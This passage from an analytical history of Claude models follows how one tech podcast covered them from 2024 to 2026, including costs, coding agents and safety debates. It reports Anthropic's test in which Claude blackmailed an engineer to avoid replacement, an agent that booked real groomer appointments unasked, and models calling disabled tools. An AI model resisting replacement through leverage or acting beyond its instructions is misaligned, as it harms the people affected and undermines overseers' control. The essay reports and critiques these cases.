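Anthropic had trained the new Sonnet to resist such attacks but still recommended precautions. Willison quoted its list: a separate virtual machine, little access to sensitive data, a short list of permitted websites, and a human who supervises sensitive tasks. The coffee test shows why people would find this advice hard to follow. Claude can't buy anything without a way to pay, and it is much less useful if it can visit only a few approved sites. The hosts did watch Claude during the test, and the worst likely outcome was an order of six flat whites.

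Chris had discussed malicious uses in September, when the hosts reviewed OpenAI's o1. The hosts later talked about the impact of computer use for more than half an hour, but their notes contain no warning about the risk of letting a model run a machine. They also had a product to sell in the same area, and invited listeners to reserve an "AI Workspace Computer" from Simtheory. Six days later they discussed "Self Driving Computers" for another 33 minutes.

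### "Shilling for Sonnet"

By February 2025 the hosts had praised Sonnet so often that they felt a need to address it. On 7 February they spent eight minutes on "Addressing our Shilling for Sonnet & My Week with o1 Experience". Using o1, the main competitor, for a week was a sensible way to respond, though it's unclear from the heading which brother did it.

Their praise for Sonnet's coding had good outside support. Willison used the model through the second half of 2024 to build small web tools. For one of them, a timeline of browser features, language models wrote 95% of the code, though he did "a whole lot of assembly and iterating" to finish it. Another, for exploring large data files, was useful but had a faulty button. In December he reported on WebDev Arena, where visitors compare two web applications built by different models from the same prompt. The October Sonnet led with about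 1,213 points, and the runner-up, an experimental Gemini, had 1,017. By the same formula as before, that gap implies that voters would prefer Sonnet about 76% of the time, a much clearer lead than the near tie of March. However, the comparison covered only one style of web programming. When Willison asked for an application without React, a popular toolkit, both models used it anyway because the site's hidden instructions required it.

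The hosts didn't always favor Claude. In November 2024, after OpenAI improved GPT-4o's creative writing, they titled an episode "CLAUDE WHO?" and had the updated model compete with Sonnet in a rap battle. By February, o1 was a tougher competitor. Willison had found its code about as good as Sonnet's, at least in Python, JavaScript and Bash, and noticeably faster to generate.

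## Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7, 2025 and 2026: coding agents, cost and risk claims

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, three weeks after the hosts of the This Day in AI Podcast discussed their "shilling for Sonnet". It also released an early version of Claude Code, a program that runs in a developer's terminal. Claude Code opens a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, so the developer doesn't have to copy code to and from a chatbot. On 28 February the hosts spent 33 minutes on the model and almost twenty on Claude Code and the future of agents. They also gave the model a boom factor, but their notes don't include the score or a verdict on its code.

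The hosts of the This Day in AI Podcast were clearer about Claude Sonnet 4.5. In October 2025 they titled a twenty-minute discussion of it "It's REALLY good", the same words they had used for the small Claude 3 Haiku eighteen months earlier. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, seems to have made a deeper impression. In the podcast's 24 April episode, *We Committed Fraud with OpenAI's New Image Model (and Called Mum)* (2026), one host named it as one of only two real breakthroughs of recent months, because "all of a sudden agentic stuff worked". The transcript has no speaker labels, so this praise can be attributed only to the show, not to Chris specifically.

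### Opus 4.6 and handing over whole tasks

Chris's own views are much easier to find for Opus 4.6. Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI followed within hours with its coding model Codex 5.3. The brothers compared the two in This Day in AI Podcast's *Is the ChatGPT Era Over?* (2026).

Chris had spent the previous weeks running agents repeatedly on the same problem to improve Simtheory, and he reran those examples with Opus 4.6. He called it "solid" because it worked through each task on the first attempt without losing track. Opus 4.5 had sometimes run out of context when it called many tools at once. Opus 4.6 handled this better, even though he had limited it to 200,000 tokens to save money. He admitted that this was anecdotal, but he had watched many models attempt the same job, so his impression is stronger evidence than the result of a single video game.

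He attributed the improvement to a change in how the models worked. Earlier models would reason for fifteen minutes and then produce one long answer. Opus 4.6 worked in a short loop, in which it called a tool, read the result, compared it with the plan and chose the next small step. Many of the tools were old Unix programs such as grep, which finds the lines in a file that contain a given phrase. An agent that uses grep can read twenty relevant lines of a file without reading the other five thousand, so it uses fewer tokens and has less irrelevant text to confuse it.

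This changed Chris's mind about programming models. He said he had dismissed the industry's emphasis on code but had come to see that the same tools help with office work. A model that can write a short program to produce a Word document doesn't need to write out the whole file format, which might take 50,000 tokens. He therefore thought a model tuned for code could match a more expensive general model on many jobs unrelated to software.

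Chris's review doesn't mention refusals, the main complaint of 2023. The only problem was that Claude did too much. As a prank, Chris had it phone groomers about a pig, and it made three real appointments, so he had to call the groomers and apologize.

Michael called the wider change a move from chat to "delegation", where the user hands over a whole task and comes back for the result. Chris found delegation productive and "deeply stressful". If he gave agents ten tasks, he had to check which files they had changed and whether the changes fitted together. He didn't believe people who boasted online that an agent had built them a profitable business unattended, because he worked with these models every day and couldn't see how anyone had prompted one well enough to do that.

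As a remedy, he proposed having software do more of the checking. Simtheory already stored the purpose of each file edit, checked whether the edit had achieved it, and rejected the edit if not. That should catch plenty of careless mistakes, although a model that misunderstood the purpose may well approve an edit based on the same error. A week later, in This Day in AI Podcast's *Am I Even Needed Anymore?* (2026), Chris described an evening when he had a feature working at 9pm and decided to change its architecture, with agents running in three tabs. By 2am he had about thirty altered files, no idea what they did, and nothing working.

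### What a day of agents costs

Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as Opus 4.5. It could take in a million tokens at once, but Anthropic charged $10 and $37.50 for prompts over 200,000 tokens. Those rates were double for input and 50% higher for output, though the hosts recalled them as $15 and $35, and Chris spoke of paying "triple the price" for a long prompt. He called the million-token option "lazy mode" because it let people give all their material to an expensive model when a cheaper one could have sorted it first.

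OpenAI had not yet set an API price for Codex 5.3, so the hosts assumed it would match Codex 5.2, at $1.75 and $14. Chris thought Codex 5.2 already performed as well as Opus 4.5 in his own work. He said that even if Opus 4.6 was 10% or 15% better, Codex was four or five times cheaper, and he would rather improve his workflow than pay the difference.

The gap in list prices was smaller than that. A job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $7.50 with Opus 4.6 and $3.15 with Codex 5.2, before any discount for repeated text. Paying more than twice as much for a 10% advantage still looks like a bad deal when an agent is sorting email all day. On harder work, the developer's time matters more than the price of tokens. Someone who earns $60 an hour recovers the $4.35 difference if the better model saves five minutes of repairs. Chris moved some way toward this view within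 a week, when he said that Opus 4.6 at its highest setting was "really value for money" on important tasks he couldn't otherwise finish.

Chris guessed that it would cost "nearly $10,000" to leave agents running for 24 hours, as some people claimed to do. He gave no arithmetic, and Michael thought Chris had in mind an OpenAI researcher who had reported spending that amount. An agent normally sends its context to the model again at every step. At the model's prices, a step with 200,000 tokens of context and a 2,000-token reply costs $1.05. An agent taking one step every thirty seconds would take 2,880 steps in a day, which would cost about $3,000. Three or four such agents working in parallel would reach Chris's figure.

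If prompt caching covered nearly all of the context, at a tenth of the normal price, the same agent would spend roughly $430 a day, plus the cost of storing new text. It would then take more than twenty agents to spend $10,000 a day. With a full million-token context and no caching, each step would cost about $10, and $10,000 would pay for fewer than a thousand steps. So his guess was reasonable for a large team of agents or a badly designed one, but far too high for one agent with a sensible setup.

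On 20 February, in This Day in AI Podcast's *Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 & The OpenClaw Hire* (2026), Chris gave the example of an agent taking eighty steps with a million tokens each, which he said would cost $160 even at Google's price. That implies $2 per million tokens. If the agent instead wrote small programs to pick out the relevant text, he said, the whole job might need only 200,000 tokens.

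At the standard Opus rate, that much input costs $1. The actual cost would be higher because each step also includes instructions and tool descriptions. But the example suggests that an agent's design can affect cost much more than the choice of model. It also weakens Chris's complaint, in the same episode, that he couldn't afford any of the top models for loops of eighty or a hundred steps.

Chris also worried about companies depending on a single supplier. He said a business that had reorganized its staff around one provider's agents would have to accept a 50% price rise, so it should keep the ability to switch. That's sensible advice, and Simtheory sells the ability to switch between providers.

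### Sonnet 4.6 and the Opus 4.7 "regression"

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 in mid-February at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. According to an AI-written summary of the 20 February episode, the hosts treated it as a cheaper alternative to Opus 4.6 with similar abilities. Michael showed a comparison with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which each model had to research the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fears and build a "doom center" where Hinton could monitor them. Partway through, Michael noticed that he had run Opus instead of Sonnet. Opus made the better-looking page, but only after he corrected it for opening the wrong tool.

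Chris spent the first half of that week with Opus 4.6 on its highest setting. He called it "just brilliant" and said he often waited two minutes or more for a response. The delay bothered him because he couldn't safely start a second task in the same project while the first agent was still changing files.

Opus 4.7 came out in April to a much cooler reception. Its vision had improved, and it could take images of up to 3.75 megapixels. But in the 24 April episode of the This Day in AI Podcast, one host, identified in the episode notes as Michael, said the "vibes" were off. He said the model explained less and rushed into using tools, and he had gone back to Opus 4.6. It was therefore probably Chris who said in the same episode that he kept returning to Opus 4.7 because he wanted the best model available. When the two hosts called the model a regression two weeks later, they may not have been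 equally convinced.

The complaint about price was firmer, because Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens differently and can use up to 35% more of them for the same words. Anthropic kept the price per token the same, so text that had cost $5 to send could now cost up to $6.75. Claude Code had also been getting worse. When the hosts asked in 2024 whether Sonnet was getting dumber, they had only suspicion to go on, but this time Anthropic admitted that it had lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium. Loukides wrote that many developers had left for the rival tool Cursor, but recommended Anthropic's public account of the fault as a model for other companies.

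By then OpenAI had lost the price advantage that had impressed Chris in February. Its new GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and the output price was $5 higher than Opus 4.7's. The bargains were now open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6, which cost $0.60 for input and $2.80 for output.

The hosts suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were still charging too little. One of them reported that investors were paying 70% of the real cost of tokens, since OpenAI "burns 70% of their revenue", compared with 33% for Anthropic. He got these numbers from Kimi K2.6, which is a poor source, and he misinterpreted them. A company that loses 70 cents for every dollar it earns has costs of $1.70, so investors would be covering about 41% of OpenAI's costs, not 70%, and about 25% of Anthropic's. If even the lower figure is roughly right, a developer who builds a business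 on today's prices is taking a real risk.

### Resignations and "plotting" in February 2026

The brothers discussed the risks of these models at the end of the 13 February episode. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, had just resigned in a public letter warning of a world "in peril". Zoë Hitzig had left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. Michael mistakenly attributed Hitzig's *New York Times* article to Sharma, although the song he had made for the episode was correct.

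Michael scoffed that people who leave AI companies want to build a personal brand and don't hand back their shares. He also dismissed tests in which a model misbehaves after learning that its developer will shut it down. He thought the model was only playing a role, and he called safety work of this kind "marketing hype". Chris said he agreed, but he made a narrower argument. He found it "kind of silly" to think that agents were plotting against their users, because a model acts only when somebody prompts it, and an automated loop just prompts it repeatedly. He said models don't have goals of their own "yet".

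He offered no view of Sharma's reasons for leaving, and his argument doesn't answer Sharma's letter, because the concerns in it don't depend on a model that schemes. Sharma wrote about several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons, and about how hard people find it to act on their values.

The argument is more relevant to the shutdown tests. Anthropic published the best-known one in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Researchers told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Even when the emails said the replacement shared Claude's values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic said it had deliberately left the model few other options,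 and that Claude preferred ethical means, such as pleading with managers, when those were available.

Chris's remark about Michael's example, "You're literally handing it the tools", applies well to this test. The 84% figure is not the chance that Claude will blackmail an ordinary customer, but customers also give agents tools and goals. In the same episode, Chris looked forward to agents with their own email addresses, phone numbers and means of payment. An agent with a real email account can do damage even if it is only playing a part.

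The user chooses the goal, but that also matters less than Chris suggested, because the agent chooses most of the steps and can take a harmful one without a secret motive. Chris had seen a harmless version of this when he asked for a joke and got three appointments with pig groomers. He also said in February that models sometimes tried to call tools after he had switched them all off.

### Mythos

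In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave some large companies early access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems first. The Law Bytes Podcast (2026) described Mythos as possibly the biggest AI story of the year, and the lawyers on Paul, Weiss' *The Curious Case of Claude Mythos Preview* described talk of a "step change" in what models could do.

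Anthropic had published Mythos's scores beside those of Opus 4.7, but one host of the Sharkeys' show said he wasn't "buying in any of that" without being able to see the model. The transcript doesn't show whether this was Chris. The host called the announcement a media narrative and guessed that Anthropic had put all its resources into a model that was too expensive to sell, as he thought OpenAI had done before GPT-5.

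It was fair to ask for evidence in April, when few outsiders could test the model. But a model can be both expensive and dangerous, so the guess about cost was a weak argument against the stated reason. Later in the year Anthropic put Mythos 5 on the market alongside Claude Fable 5, and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reported that Mythos 5 could crack software that people had believed secure. So the model was real and could break into software, though cost may still have played some part in the delay.

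The hosts took other dangers seriously in that April episode. They used OpenAI's new image model to forge a letter from the local council, which fooled their mother, and a planning notice, which Chris's neighbors believed until the brothers got nervous and deleted it. They also discussed agents that download malicious code and pass a company's data to criminals. One host proposed an "agent firewall", in which another AI would check everything an agent tried to send out. This safety measure would help whether the agent had been fooled, had made a mistake or was pursuing its own aim.
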